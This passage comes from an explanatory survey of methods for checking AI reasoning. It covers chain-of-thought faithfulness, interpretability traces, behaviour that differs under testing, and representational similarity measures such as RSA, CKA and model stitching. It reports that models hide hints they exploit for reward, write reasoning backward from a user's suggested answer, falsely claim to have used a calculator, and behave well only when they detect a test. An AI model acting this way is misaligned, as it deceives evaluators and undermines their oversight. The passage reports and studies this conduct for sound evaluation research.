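The wording of hints also affects how often a model acknowledges them. In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8 per cent of cases, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues found. Young's hints were more explicit, the judging criteria were broader, and the model itself may have changed between the studies. A disclosure rate therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, hint and judge.

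Disclosure rates could also be too low or too high as measures of faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which used a similar professor hint on three small models, argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It also warns against checking only whether the hint is mentioned, because a model can mention a hint that did not influence its reasoning.

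These experiments have a further weakness for an evaluator who wants to know the reason behind a correct answer. The hints pointed to wrong answers, so the changed answer already showed that something had gone wrong. One experiment that Young describes also used helpful hints. Elijah Cornish and Anna Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. They tested only one model on one kind of puzzle, but if the pattern holds more widely, written reasoning is least informative when the answer is right.

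Training can make the problem worse. Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned to exploit hints for reward, and those models mentioned the hints less than 2 per cent of the time. Evaluators also lose information if they see only the final reply. Using a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final replies. Young calls this suppression, but a short reply leaves out most of the reasoning anyway, so the gap alone doesn't show that the models were hiding anything.

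### When the internal trace contradicts the explanation

In hint experiments, researchers know which hint they planted but have to infer its influence from changes in the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic looked for that influence inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model whose activations break down into features, each of which tends to respond to something a person can recognise, such as a number ending in 6. They then drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features contribute to one another and to the next word. To check the graph, they changed some features in the original model.

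One of their examples was the sum 36 + 59. The model worked along several paths at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. When the researchers asked the model how it had got there, its output described the method taught in school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens.

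The same feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was active in quite different texts, including a citation where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature adds last digits.

The model added correctly but gave a wrong explanation of its method. The researchers suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. An evaluator who relied on the explanation would have named the wrong algorithm, even though the model had no apparent reason to hide anything.

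In another example, the model worked backward from the user's answer to write the steps that were supposed to support it. The user asked it to find the cosine of 23,423 and multiply it by 5, and said they had got 4 by hand. The model cannot calculate this cosine directly. The graph showed it combining the user's 4 with the upcoming multiplication by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers weakened the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5, the model became less likely to write 0.8.

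The researchers also ran a check that needs no access to the model's internals. When they changed the user's suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to arrive at the new one. On a problem that required the square root of 64, which the model can calculate, the chain of thought arrived at 8 whatever the user suggested. The output test and the internal trace therefore identified the same chain of thought as genuine. An evaluator who suspects that a model is working backwards from a hint can often find out by varying the hint.

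The graphs showed how the model used the hint but not why it used it, because the method does not trace how attention selects which words to use. The researchers also chose simple problems and had a good idea of what they would find. When the model was asked for the same cosine without a hint, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation, but it captures only part of what happens in the model, so the researchers could not rule one out.

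### Scoring the mismatch

Drawing and reading these graphs by hand takes too long for routine use. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) automated the comparison for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. For each sentence in a chain of thought, their method selects a few words that the model was uncertain about and that would change what follows if replaced. It traces a small circuit for those words and compresses the circuit into a list of numbers. It then makes a second list for the same sentence by averaging the model's activations at a middle layer.

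The method then builds two networks of sentences, one from the circuits and one from the averaged activations, with links between successive sentences and between similar ones. It compares the networks using the fused Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the sentences in one with those in the other as closely as possible and adds up the remaining differences in their content and links. A large distance counts as a sign of unfaithful reasoning. The researchers trained the method on examples that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful.

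On four sets of questions, covering logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine, the score agreed with the human labels in 69 to 78 per cent of cases, compared with 53 to 74 per cent for a language model that only read the text and followed a detailed marking guide. The internal evidence seems to help, although the method still got at least a fifth of the cases wrong. It also transferred poorly between some subjects. When it was trained on algebra and tested on another subject, or the reverse, a combined measure of its precision and recall usually fell by more than half.

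Two features of the design limit what the score can show. First, the people who labelled the examples judged the written reasoning by criteria such as whether it seemed to justify an answer chosen beforehand, and nobody knew the model's true mechanism. High agreement therefore means that the score matches human judgements of faithfulness, which could be wrong in cases like 36 + 59, where the explanation sounds plausible. Second, the score represents the text by the model's own activations while it processes that text. Shen and colleagues are therefore comparing two internal summaries, and a large distance between them is only indirect evidence that the words are false. A better check would use models whose mechanisms researchers had built themselves.

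### A model that behaves well only under test

Contrast tests and hint experiments both assume that a model behaves in a test much as it does elsewhere. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, examines what follows if that is false. Suppose one model is aligned, meaning that it follows its developers' intentions everywhere, and another does so only when something about the conversation suggests a test. The signal could be an unusual prompt format or a typical kind of question, and the model need not understand what a test is. Santos-Grueiro proves that testing cannot tell the two apart under three assumptions:

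- The evaluator observes behaviour in only a finite set of interactions.
- A model's behaviour can depend on a signal that correlates with being tested.
- There are two possible models that behave identically in all the tested interactions but differently in others.

Both models produce any given set of test results with the same probability, so no rule for judging the results can tell the models apart, and repeating the tests does not help.

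The theorem depends mostly on its third assumption, which is close to the conclusion itself. It doesn't show how likely ordinary training is to produce the second kind of model, which an evaluator would want to know. Santos-Grueiro offers two demonstrations that such a model is possible. In one, a simulated grid with pools of lava, every test layout had blue guardrails around the bridge, but only half the layouts in later use did. One agent consistently avoided the lava, while the other took a risky short cut where there were few guardrails. Their failure rates were 0.009 and 0.008 per cent in the tests, and 0.024 and 48.4 per cent in later use.

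The other demonstration used Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model. Santos-Grueiro trained it on about 1,500 examples to output one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a different label when they announced deployment. It did this perfectly on new questions, but when he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases. Two-thirds of its outputs contained neither label, and 959 of the remaining 960 were the label for evaluation. The model's behaviour depended on particular words, so an evaluator who varied those words would have noticed the odd outputs. The experiment shows only that someone can train such a model on purpose.

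Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how far a model's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let I be the mutual information between what the model observes and whether it is in a test, which measures how much the observations reveal about whether it is being tested. If tests and ordinary use are equally common, the probability of any action can differ between them by at most √(2I). The maximum difference is ten percentage points when I = 0.005 nats, and zero when I = 0. Evaluators can therefore narrow the gap without examining the model's internals by making tests look more like ordinary use, although they would need to know which clues the model could detect.

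The theorem covers only evidence from outputs. If the two models process the test questions differently, their activations could distinguish them even when their answers match. Researchers could also intervene on a model's recognition that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that current tools can do this reliably. Evaluators who record activations still need a way to decide whether two sets reflect the same mechanism.

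## What do representational similarity analysis and CKA measure?

An evaluator with full access to the activations of two networks still cannot compare them unit by unit, because their units don't correspond. *Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) describes the same problem in neuroscience, where it is difficult to decide which unit of a computer model corresponds to which recorded cell or part of a brain scan. Its method avoids matching units by comparing how each system relates the inputs to one another.

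Representational similarity analysis (RSA) has three steps:

1. Give both systems the same inputs and record the activations at one layer of each.
2. For each system, measure the distance between the activation patterns for every pair of inputs, and put the distances in a table.
3. Correlate the two tables, counting each pair of inputs once.

A hundred pictures give 4,950 pairwise distances whether a layer has fifty units or five thousand, so the tables of distances for different layers are the same size. According to Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, the table shows which distinctions between inputs a representation emphasises and which it plays down. The score can change depending on which distance measure and type of correlation researchers choose.

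### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares relations between inputs, but it starts from similarities instead of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Let X be a table of one network's activations, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same for the other network. First centre both tables by subtracting each column's average from its entries. Linear CKA is then

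CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator measures how closely each unit in one network varies with each unit in the other over the inputs, then adds up the squares of those values. The denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1. Kornblith and colleagues point out that you can also get the numerator by building a table of similarities between inputs for each network, multiplying the matching entries of the two tables, and adding up the products.

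RSA with straight-line distances and linear CKA both ignore rotation and uniform scaling. Rotation turns the whole cloud of activation patterns without changing the distances between them. Reordering the units counts as a rotation in this broad sense, and so does replacing each unit with a suitable mixture of the others. Uniform scaling multiplies every activation by the same number. Neither change has to affect the network's answers, because the next layer's weights can compensate.

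The next layer could also compensate if some directions were stretched more than others, and older methods based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignore such stretching too. Kornblith and colleagues argue against this because a score that ignores all reversible linear changes usually can't distinguish any two representations if the layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. They also found that networks trained from different random weights tend to share their largest directions of variation, which suggests that scale carries information. CKA therefore gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more.

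To test the methods, the researchers trained ten image classifiers of the same design from different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they checked whether each method rated the layer at the same depth in another network as the most similar. CKA identified the correct layer 99.3 per cent of the time, compared with 45.4 per cent for linear regression and between 1.4 and 15.1 per cent for the CCA methods. CKA's advantage was much smaller on transformers, where all the methods found some correspondence. CKA can evidently identify corresponding stages of processing, but the test did not include networks known to follow different rules.

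### The shape-sorter and the colour-sorter

We can work through a smaller version of the two sorters by hand, using four pictures: a red square, a blue square, a red triangle and a blue triangle. If squares are 1 and triangles are −1, shape is (1, 1, −1, −1) over the four pictures. If red is 1 and blue is −1, colour is (1, −1, 1, −1). The first network's single hidden unit carries shape, and the second's carries colour.

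The CKA score is 0 because multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0. RSA compares the distances between the six pairs of pictures. The shape network has a distance of 0 for the two pairs with the same shape and 2 for the other four, and the colour network does the same for pairs with the same colour. Pairs that are close together in one network are far apart in the other, and the correlation between the two sets of distances is −0.5.

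If the test set contains only red squares and blue triangles, several of each, then shape and colour have the same value on every picture. The two networks therefore have identical activations, and both scores are 1. Some researchers call this kind of false match the mimic effect. Like a contrast test, RSA and CKA can separate two cues only on inputs where the cues disagree.

A third network shows the opposite error. It has the shape unit and a second unit that carries colour at three times the strength. The second unit's outgoing weight is zero, so colour never affects the output, and the network gives the same answers as the shape network on every picture. The numerator of the CKA fraction is 4² = 16. The denominator is 4 × √(4² + 36²), or about 145, because the colour unit contributes 36 where the shape unit contributes 4. The score is therefore about 0.11.

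| Networks compared | Pictures | Same answers? | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | All four combinations | No | 0 | −0.5 |
| Shape and colour | Red squares and blue triangles only | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Shape, and shape with unused colour | All four combinations | Yes | 0.11 | −0.44 |
| Colour, and shape with unused colour | All four combinations | No | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An evaluator who relied on the scores would group the third network with the colour-sorter, although the third network sorts by shape. The scores describe the layer correctly, since most of its variation comes from colour, but the evaluator would be wrong to infer that the network uses colour to sort.

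### One function, many representations

The problem also arises when a network, unlike the third one, uses everything it stores. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) shows this for networks with two linear layers, whose output is W₂W₁x for an input x. Suppose Q is any invertible matrix, meaning one whose effect another matrix Q⁻¹ can undo. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, the two changes cancel, so the output stays the same for every input, but the hidden activations become Q times what they were.

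For example, a network might output both the shape and the colour of each picture, with one hidden unit for shape and one for colour. If Q triples the colour unit's activation, the next layer can divide its colour weight by three. Both versions give the same output and use both signals, but the CKA between them on the four pictures is only 0.78.

Braun and colleagues derived formulas for every pair of weight matrices that solves such a task as well as possible. Most of these solutions put almost no constraint on the hidden layer's activations. In one demonstration, a network learned where items belong in a hierarchy, and the researchers chose weights that arranged its hidden activations in the shape of an elephant while still giving the right outputs. When they moved the weights gradually through the set of solutions, the RSA scores between networks with the same function fluctuated unpredictably.

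Two kinds of solution don't have this freedom. A minimum weight-norm solution has the smallest possible sum of squared weights. A minimum representation-norm solution has the smallest possible sum of squared hidden activations and squared output weights. Solutions of the same kind can differ only by rotations and reflections of their hidden activations, which RSA and CKA ignore, so the training data completely determine the table of similarities. But the two kinds generally have different tables, so comparing a network of one kind with one of the other gives an imperfect score even if they compute the same function.

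### Why noise in the weights matters

These solutions are relevant to real networks only if something pushes networks towards them. Braun and colleagues considered several possible pressures. The need to perform well on new data doesn't do this, because performance depends on the overall function, and many hidden layers can support the same function. The need for robustness to noisy inputs doesn't either. Random noise of variance σ² in the inputs adds an expected error of (σ²/2)‖W₂W₁‖², which depends on the weights only through the product W₂W₁. This product stays the same when Q and Q⁻¹ cancel.

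Noise in the weights has a different effect. If H is the table of hidden activations, P is the number of training examples and the noise in each layer has a suitable scale, the expected error is

(‖H‖² + ‖W₂‖² + a constant) / 2P

Errors in the output weights do more damage when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the input weights do more damage when the output weights are large. A network that is as robust as possible to this noise must therefore keep both small, which makes it a minimum representation-norm solution with a unique table of similarities. In the shape network with unused colour, a small random change to the zero weight would let a strong colour signal into the output, which can't happen in the plain shape network.

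These proofs cover linear networks, but Braun and colleagues found similar behaviour in a network with ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. They trained it to recognise handwritten digits, then changed its weights until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. It still put every training image in the same class as before. In a separate test, they added unused units, duplicated existing ones or rescaled them, without changing the network's function. When they then added noise to the weights, the altered networks lost accuracy faster than the originals, although those with duplicated units lost it more slowly than the other altered networks.

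The elephant networks were deliberately edited, and ordinary training would be unlikely to produce them. Many training procedures include a penalty on large weights, which would tend to shrink an unused colour unit. Braun and colleagues suggest that such pressures may explain why different systems often develop similar representations, but warn against assuming that this has happened in a particular network.

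### Copies, scales and spare units

In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) extended the analysis to networks with one hidden layer of nonlinear units. They proved that a broad class of weight changes that preserve a network's function can affect the hidden activations only by adding, duplicating or rescaling features. A feature here is one unit's activations over the inputs. The table of similarities then splits into an essential part, from features that the function needs, and an auxiliary part, from everything else.

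Theiss and colleagues use the example of XOR, where the network should answer yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. Training small networks from random weights produced two families of solutions, which agree on the task but give different outputs on other inputs. The two families' tables were nearly uncorrelated. Theiss and colleagues then took a network from one family, added a unit with no effect on the output, duplicated it and rescaled both copies. The network still computed the same function, but its table now closely resembled the other family's. As in the linear case, choosing the solution with the smallest norm restores a unique table under certain conditions, with each feature weighted by its contribution to the function.

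Duplicate features alone can bring CKA down almost to zero. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, imagine two networks that compute the same function from the same two features, which are uncorrelated over the inputs. The first network has M copies of one feature and one copy of the other, and the second network has the reverse. Each network divides each feature's outgoing weight among its copies, so the outputs are identical. The CKA between the networks is 2M/(M² + 1), which is 1 when M = 1, about 0.2 when M = 10 and 0.02 when M = 100. Removing the duplicates before computing CKA would return the score to 1.

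Models that perform alike can also have low similarity scores without any editing. *Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) compared eight vision models by how well a simple linear readout could recover physical measurements from their activations. Across the 28 pairs, CKA had no detectable relation to the difference in accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.03). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had a CKA of 0.412 and differed by 0.008 in R², while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had a higher CKA, 0.881, but differed more, by 0.033. The paper suggests that many different arrangements of activations could supply the measurements, because there were only five quantities to recover from about a thousand activations. The finding concerns information that a readout can extract, and the models may use that information differently in their own tasks.

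### Symmetries in the inputs

The inputs can also allow different representations that work equally well. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its preferred direction and not at all to directions more than 90 degrees away. The preferred directions are 90 degrees apart, but the whole set can be rotated by any angle, and a linear readout can still recover the direction perfectly.

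If the units' preferred directions are north, east, south and west, each of those four inputs activates a single unit, and no two inputs activate the same one. If all the preferred directions rotate by 45 degrees, each input activates two units equally and shares one with each neighbour. The similarity between neighbouring inputs, as a fraction of an input's similarity with itself, rises from 0 to 0.5. The CKA between the two arrangements on those four inputs is 0.82, although neither arrangement is better.

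Trained networks showed the same effect. The researchers rotated one image of a handwritten Japanese character to 180 angles and trained 1,000 networks to compress and reconstruct the rotated images. The networks settled on different starting angles by chance. CKA between two networks fell as the difference between their starting angles grew (correlation −0.91), while a network's reconstruction error was nearly uncorrelated with its starting angle (0.03).

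When units respond to a fixed range of directions, the effect shrinks quickly as more units are added, so it may be small in a wide layer. But training sometimes caused many units to line up in just four directions, or silenced all but four units, and the effect returned. The two arrangements are equivalent only for tasks that treat all directions alike, so the starting angle may matter if upright images have a special meaning. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth therefore call the effect a confound that researchers must account for, but accept that some may want to detect it.

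### When a hard task forces agreement

All these results allow networks to differ, but Yamins and Nayebi looked for conditions under which they cannot. They started from the *contravariance principle*, an informal idea from Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins. According to this principle, the harder a task is, the fewer ways a network of a given size can solve it, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

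Yamins and Nayebi define two degrees of agreement between layers of different networks. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant converts one layer's activations into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match one to one, perhaps after rescaling. The difficulty of a task for a layer is m, the smallest number of units whose nonlinear behaviour any network of that design must use in that layer to reach a given level of performance. If two networks reach that level, are weakly aligned at two successive layers, and use the units the task requires, then at least a fraction m/d of the units in the first of those layers must match one to one, where d is the layer's width. For example, if the task requires 80 of a layer's 100 units, at least 80 of the 100 must match.

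This follows because a nonlinear unit has a detectable effect on the next layer. A ReLU unit, for instance, puts a kink in its output where its input crosses zero. A linear map can't remove or move the kink, so if two networks match before and after the nonlinear step, their kinks must be in the same places.

A second theorem removes the need to assume agreement throughout the network. If two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer and every earlier layer is minimal (roughly, no unit duplicates work the others could do), then agreement spreads backwards one layer at a time, a process called zippering. Zippering can fail for certain combinations of weights, but weights drawn at random would almost never hit one. Approximate versions of both theorems allow for small errors.

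An evaluator would have trouble checking these conditions. Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether real networks are close to minimal and whether training might steer networks towards the exceptional cases. They think m/d is often moderate or high in practice, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the models use the extra units. To measure m/d, an evaluator would have to remove units or retrain narrower networks and see when performance drops.

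The theorems also guarantee agreement only over the inputs that make up the task. If those are all red squares and blue triangles, the shape unit and the colour unit match perfectly, so the guarantee holds even for two networks that will give different answers for a blue square. Copies and rescaling alone can also make ordinary RSA and CKA scores low, even when the units otherwise match one to one. Yamins and Nayebi propose "canonical" versions of both scores, which are computed after removing spare units, duplicates and differences in scale. These scores are 1 under the theorems' conditions.

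### Similarity that comes from the inputs

High scores can also mislead. Two photographs with nearly identical pixels will produce similar activations in the early layers of almost any network, so two networks may have similar tables simply because they received the same photographs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, showed this with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. They made two useless networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained one. On 20 test images, the CKA between the first layers of the useless networks was 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between the trained network and a copy trained further on similar images.

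Their correction removes the part of each table that the inputs can explain:

1. Build a table of similarities between the raw inputs, using the same measure as for the activations.
2. Find the multiple of this table that best fits the first network's table, and subtract it. Do the same for the second network.
3. Compare what is left. (CKA needs an extra adjustment here, because the remainders may no longer be valid similarity tables.)

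The corrected CKA was 0.43 for the useless pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, the order one would expect. The corrected scores still don't change under rotation or uniform scaling.

In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared a network trained on one image collection with 50 networks trained on another, and counted how many of these pairs scored clearly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of the networks' eight blocks of layers, every trained pair did so under corrected CKA. Under ordinary CKA, either none or 28 per cent did, depending on how the researchers had made the random networks. From the fifth block onwards, no more than 4 per cent did under either version. This is not necessarily a fault in the scores, because the deeper layers of networks trained on different collections may really have less in common.

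The correction would not help with the two sorters, because their tables are identical on red squares and blue triangles, and subtracting the same thing from both leaves them identical. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth add that the correction cannot in general remove the effect of symmetries either.

Even a perfect score at one layer does not show how later layers use that layer's activations. *The Geometry of Updates* (Sweeney, 2026) describes several language-model tasks that used the same prompts but required different words as answers. The activations were identical, so CKA and RSA could not distinguish the tasks, even though training on one task helped with some of the others more than with the rest. A method based only on activations picked the best task to train on 20 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Sweeney's method, which also used the model's errors on each task, picked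 it 66.7 per cent of the time. Model stitching addresses part of this gap by testing whether one network's later layers can work with another's activations.

High similarity predicts similar performance on the inputs tested. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) used a different similarity measure and found that as the score approached 1, so did the probability that two networks had nearly equal accuracy. This adds little for an evaluator who already knows that the networks give the same answers. Nearly equal accuracy was also common at low similarity, which is a reason not to treat a low score as proof of different mechanisms.

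## Can networks that rely on different cues still look alike?

In the four-picture example, the shape network and the colour network got perfect RSA and CKA scores when shape and colour agreed on every picture. That example had only two cues and one unit per network. A photograph contains many cues, and it is harder to guess whether two of them would ever agree so completely. Several groups of researchers have tested this by training networks to rely on a chosen cue and measuring how similar the networks appeared.

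### A pixel in place of a photograph

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) starts with two systems that take points on a plane as inputs and are simple enough to write as formulas. The first treats two points as similar if the straight-line distance between them is small, and the second if they lie in the same direction from the origin.

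The researchers drew 100 points in two clusters, centred on (1, 8) and (8, 1). The centres are about 9.9 units apart and their directions differ by about 76 degrees, so both systems separate the clusters, and their tables of similarities were highly correlated. The researchers then moved the centres to (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are also about 9.9 units apart but lie in the same direction, so the second system can hardly tell the clusters apart. The correlation was now low, although neither system had changed.

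Dujmović and colleagues call the first result the *mimic effect*, in which two systems that process inputs very differently get a high score because the properties they respond to happen to vary together. They call the second the *modulation effect*, in which the score for the same two systems depends on which inputs the researchers choose.

They then looked for both effects in image classifiers, using photographs in ten classes, such as cats, dogs and ships. They trained one network on the ordinary photographs. For the others, they changed one pixel in each photograph, at a position that revealed the class. Every dog photograph had its changed pixel in one place, and every ship photograph in another. These networks classified the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel, while the ordinary network did equally well with or without it. The researchers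 therefore knew that the networks relied on different cues.

The researchers chose some of the pixel positions to imitate the ordinary network. If that network represented cats and dogs as similar, they placed the cat pixel and the dog pixel close together. A computer search found positions whose distances had a rank correlation of over 0.90 with the ordinary network's distances between classes. For comparison, they made sets of positions with no correlation or a negative one.

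On photographs that contained the pixels, the RSA score between the ordinary network and the imitating networks was near the maximum, about the same as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower for the other two sets of positions. On photographs without the pixels, all the pixel networks scored low.

Moving the pixels changed the score, which should not have happened if the pixel networks had learned ordinary representations and differed only in the final step that picks a class.

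A more serious doubt is that the researchers had tuned the pixels to match their target, whereas natural cues would not be tuned this way. They therefore ran another experiment without tuning. This time the target was recordings from the human inferior temporal cortex, a part of the brain involved in recognising objects, made while people looked at faces, bodies and inanimate things. The researchers placed the pixels by hand, using only the categories. They put the pixels for animate things near one another and away from those for inanimate things, and put the pixels for faces nearer to each other than to those for bodies.

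Networks trained on these pixels matched the brain recordings as well as networks trained on the ordinary images did, even though the people recorded had never seen the pixels. Networks trained on randomly placed pixels matched them less well. Most image collections have categories that nest in this way. A cat resembles a dog more than it resembles an aeroplane in shape, colour and texture, so a network that used any one of these could produce a similar table.

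These experiments show that a shared hierarchy of categories is enough for a high score, but not that it explains the scores in earlier studies of brains and networks, and Dujmović and colleagues say so. They advise researchers to:

- compare systems on a wider variety of inputs, chosen in different ways;
- run controlled experiments that vary one suspected cue at a time;
- include inputs for which the candidate models make conflicting predictions;
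- use other measures alongside RSA, and describe a high score only as similarity in the pattern of distances.

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists would reject the whole criticism, because they hold that a system's representations get their meaning from their relations to one another. On that view, two systems with the same table represent the inputs in the same way by definition. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the table would still change with the choice of inputs. They add that the definition leaves out what many researchers want to know, such as whether a system recognises objects by their shape or by how shiny they are.

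### Simple features can hide complex ones

Braun and colleagues showed that similarity scores can also make networks that do the same thing look different. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) found in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* that this can happen because networks tend to encode easy features more strongly than hard ones.

In one experiment, small networks learned to report two features of a list of 32 inputs, each either on or off. The easy feature was whether a particular input was on, and the hard one was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. After training, the networks reported both perfectly on new lists. But in the last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in activations. Its share kept growing long after the networks had mastered it, while they were still learning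 the hard feature.

The hard feature mattered despite its small share. Shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction could reverse the network's answer about that feature for every list without affecting its answer about the easy one. This took a smaller shift than the easy feature did, because the network encoded the hard feature's two values closer together.

Lampinen and colleagues then used RSA to compare networks trained on different pairs of features. Two networks that both computed odd-or-even features looked less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. A different measure of distance gave much the same result.

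Simple arithmetic can produce this pattern. Suppose each hard-feature network's table has a correlation of 0.5 with the easy-feature network's table, and the rest of its variation is unrelated to the other tables. The two hard-feature networks' tables then have a correlation of only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 with each other.

One reason to expect such unrelated variation is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. For example, to check whether exactly one of two inputs is on, it can check that at least one is on but not both, or it can check for each of the two acceptable cases separately. Both methods give the same answer but produce different intermediate results. Lampinen and colleagues found that the gap between easy and hard features disappeared when they trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in the inputs relevant to it. Both the order of learning and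 the variety of possible methods therefore seem to contribute to the gap.

An evaluator can't correct for this by assuming that the simplest feature always dominates. On images of a single object, one family of image classifiers encoded colour most strongly, while the ResNet family encoded shape most strongly, although both had learned colour first. On images of three objects, the ResNets encoded colour and texture more strongly than shape.

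### How the units divide the work

RSA and CKA compare inputs, so they reveal little about what each unit in a network does. One network might have a separate unit for each digit it recognises, while another spreads every digit over many units. If the distances between inputs are the same in both, RSA and CKA will score the networks as alike. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a difference between decoding and encoding. Decoding concerns how well someone could read information about the inputs from the whole layer, and encoding concerns how each unit responds to the inputs.

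To test the scores, the researchers trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. Half of the networks had an extra training goal that encouraged similar responses from units that responded most strongly to the same digit, which sorted the units into groups of specialists. The researchers compared both kinds of network with ordinary ones, using 20 of each kind. They also measured similarity in encoding with the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which here matches units by how their responses relate to those of other units. Shen and colleagues used a variant that matches sentences to compare chains of thought.

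| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA with ordinary networks | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA with ordinary networks | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Similarity in encoding | 0.958 | 0.502 |
| Accuracy on heavily blurred digits | 31.8% | 28.2% |

The two kinds of network were almost equally accurate on clear digits, so the change in encoding did not make either kind rely on a shortcut. The difference in accuracy on blurred digits was small, and statistically significant only when the researchers averaged over several levels of blur. They also estimated how much each unit contributed to each answer, and found that the sets of units used for different digits overlapped less in the networks with specialists.

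RSA and CKA did detect some of the change. When the researchers made the extra goal five times as strong, RSA fell to 0.897 and CKA to 0.936, though similarity in encoding fell much further, to 0.284. Both scores ignore rotations by design, and a rotation can turn specialist units into units that respond to mixtures. Bertram and colleagues accept that nobody designed these scores to show that two networks share a circuit. Their own measure has limits too, because the extra goal changed how sharply units responded and how they connected, as well as how they were grouped, and the researchers have not yet tested the measure against known differences between circuits.

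In terms of Marr's levels, the difference between specialist and shared units is at least one of implementation. It may also be a difference in algorithm, but an evaluator would have to examine how later layers use the units to find out.

### Joining one network to another

Model stitching brings the later layers into the comparison. Researchers cut two trained networks at some layer and connect the first part of one to the last part of the other through a small joining layer. For an input x, the combined network computes

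B<sub>late</sub>(S(A<sub>early</sub>(x)))

where A<sub>early</sub> is the first part of network A, S is the joining layer and B<sub>late</sub> is the last part of network B. Researchers keep A and B fixed and train only S. They usually restrict it to a linear map plus a constant, so that it can translate between the two networks but has little power to solve the task on its own. If the combined network is at least as accurate as B, they call the two networks compatible at that layer.

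*Model Stitching*, a 2022 workshop paper, traces the method to Lenc and Vedaldi in 2015 and describes it as a useful way to measure how interchangeable two representations are. Many researchers went beyond this and argued that if B's later layers can work with A's activations, A must have extracted similar information from the input. Others went further and took successful stitching as evidence that all good networks learn roughly the same representations.

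Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, tested the inference on networks they had trained to use different cues. They put handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, with one colour for each digit, so a network could classify the images by the shape of the digit or by the colour. To control which cue each network learned, they trained a digit network on images with random background colours and a colour network on images with random digits, labelled by colour.

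They then joined the first part of the colour network to the last part of the digit network, and trained the joining layer on images where digit and colour agreed. The combined network was more accurate than the digit network at all five places where they tried joining them. At the earliest, the digit network alone scored 97.8 per cent and the combined network 99.9 per cent. By the usual standard, the two networks were fully compatible, even though one classified by colour and the other by shape.

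The result might have arisen because the colour network's early layers passed on information about the digit's shape that the network did not use itself. To test this, Smith and colleagues removed the digits. They trained a colour network on plain patches of colour, which contained no shapes, and joined it to a network trained on black-and-white digits. They also used plain patches to train and test the joining layer. The combined network labelled the patches with 100 per cent accuracy wherever they cut and joined the networks, compared with the digit network's 99.0 per cent on its own digits.

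They even got this to work without a first network. They made up ten random activation patterns, one for each digit, and created thousands of noisy copies of each. Once the joining layer had trained on these copies, the digit network's later layers could classify them too.

Similar experiments with larger networks gave mixed results. The table shows Smith and colleagues' results for a cut just before the final layer. ImageNet is a large, standard collection of photographs, and stylised photographs are altered so that texture no longer indicates the class.

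| First part | Last part | What the combined network classified | Accuracy | Last network's accuracy on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
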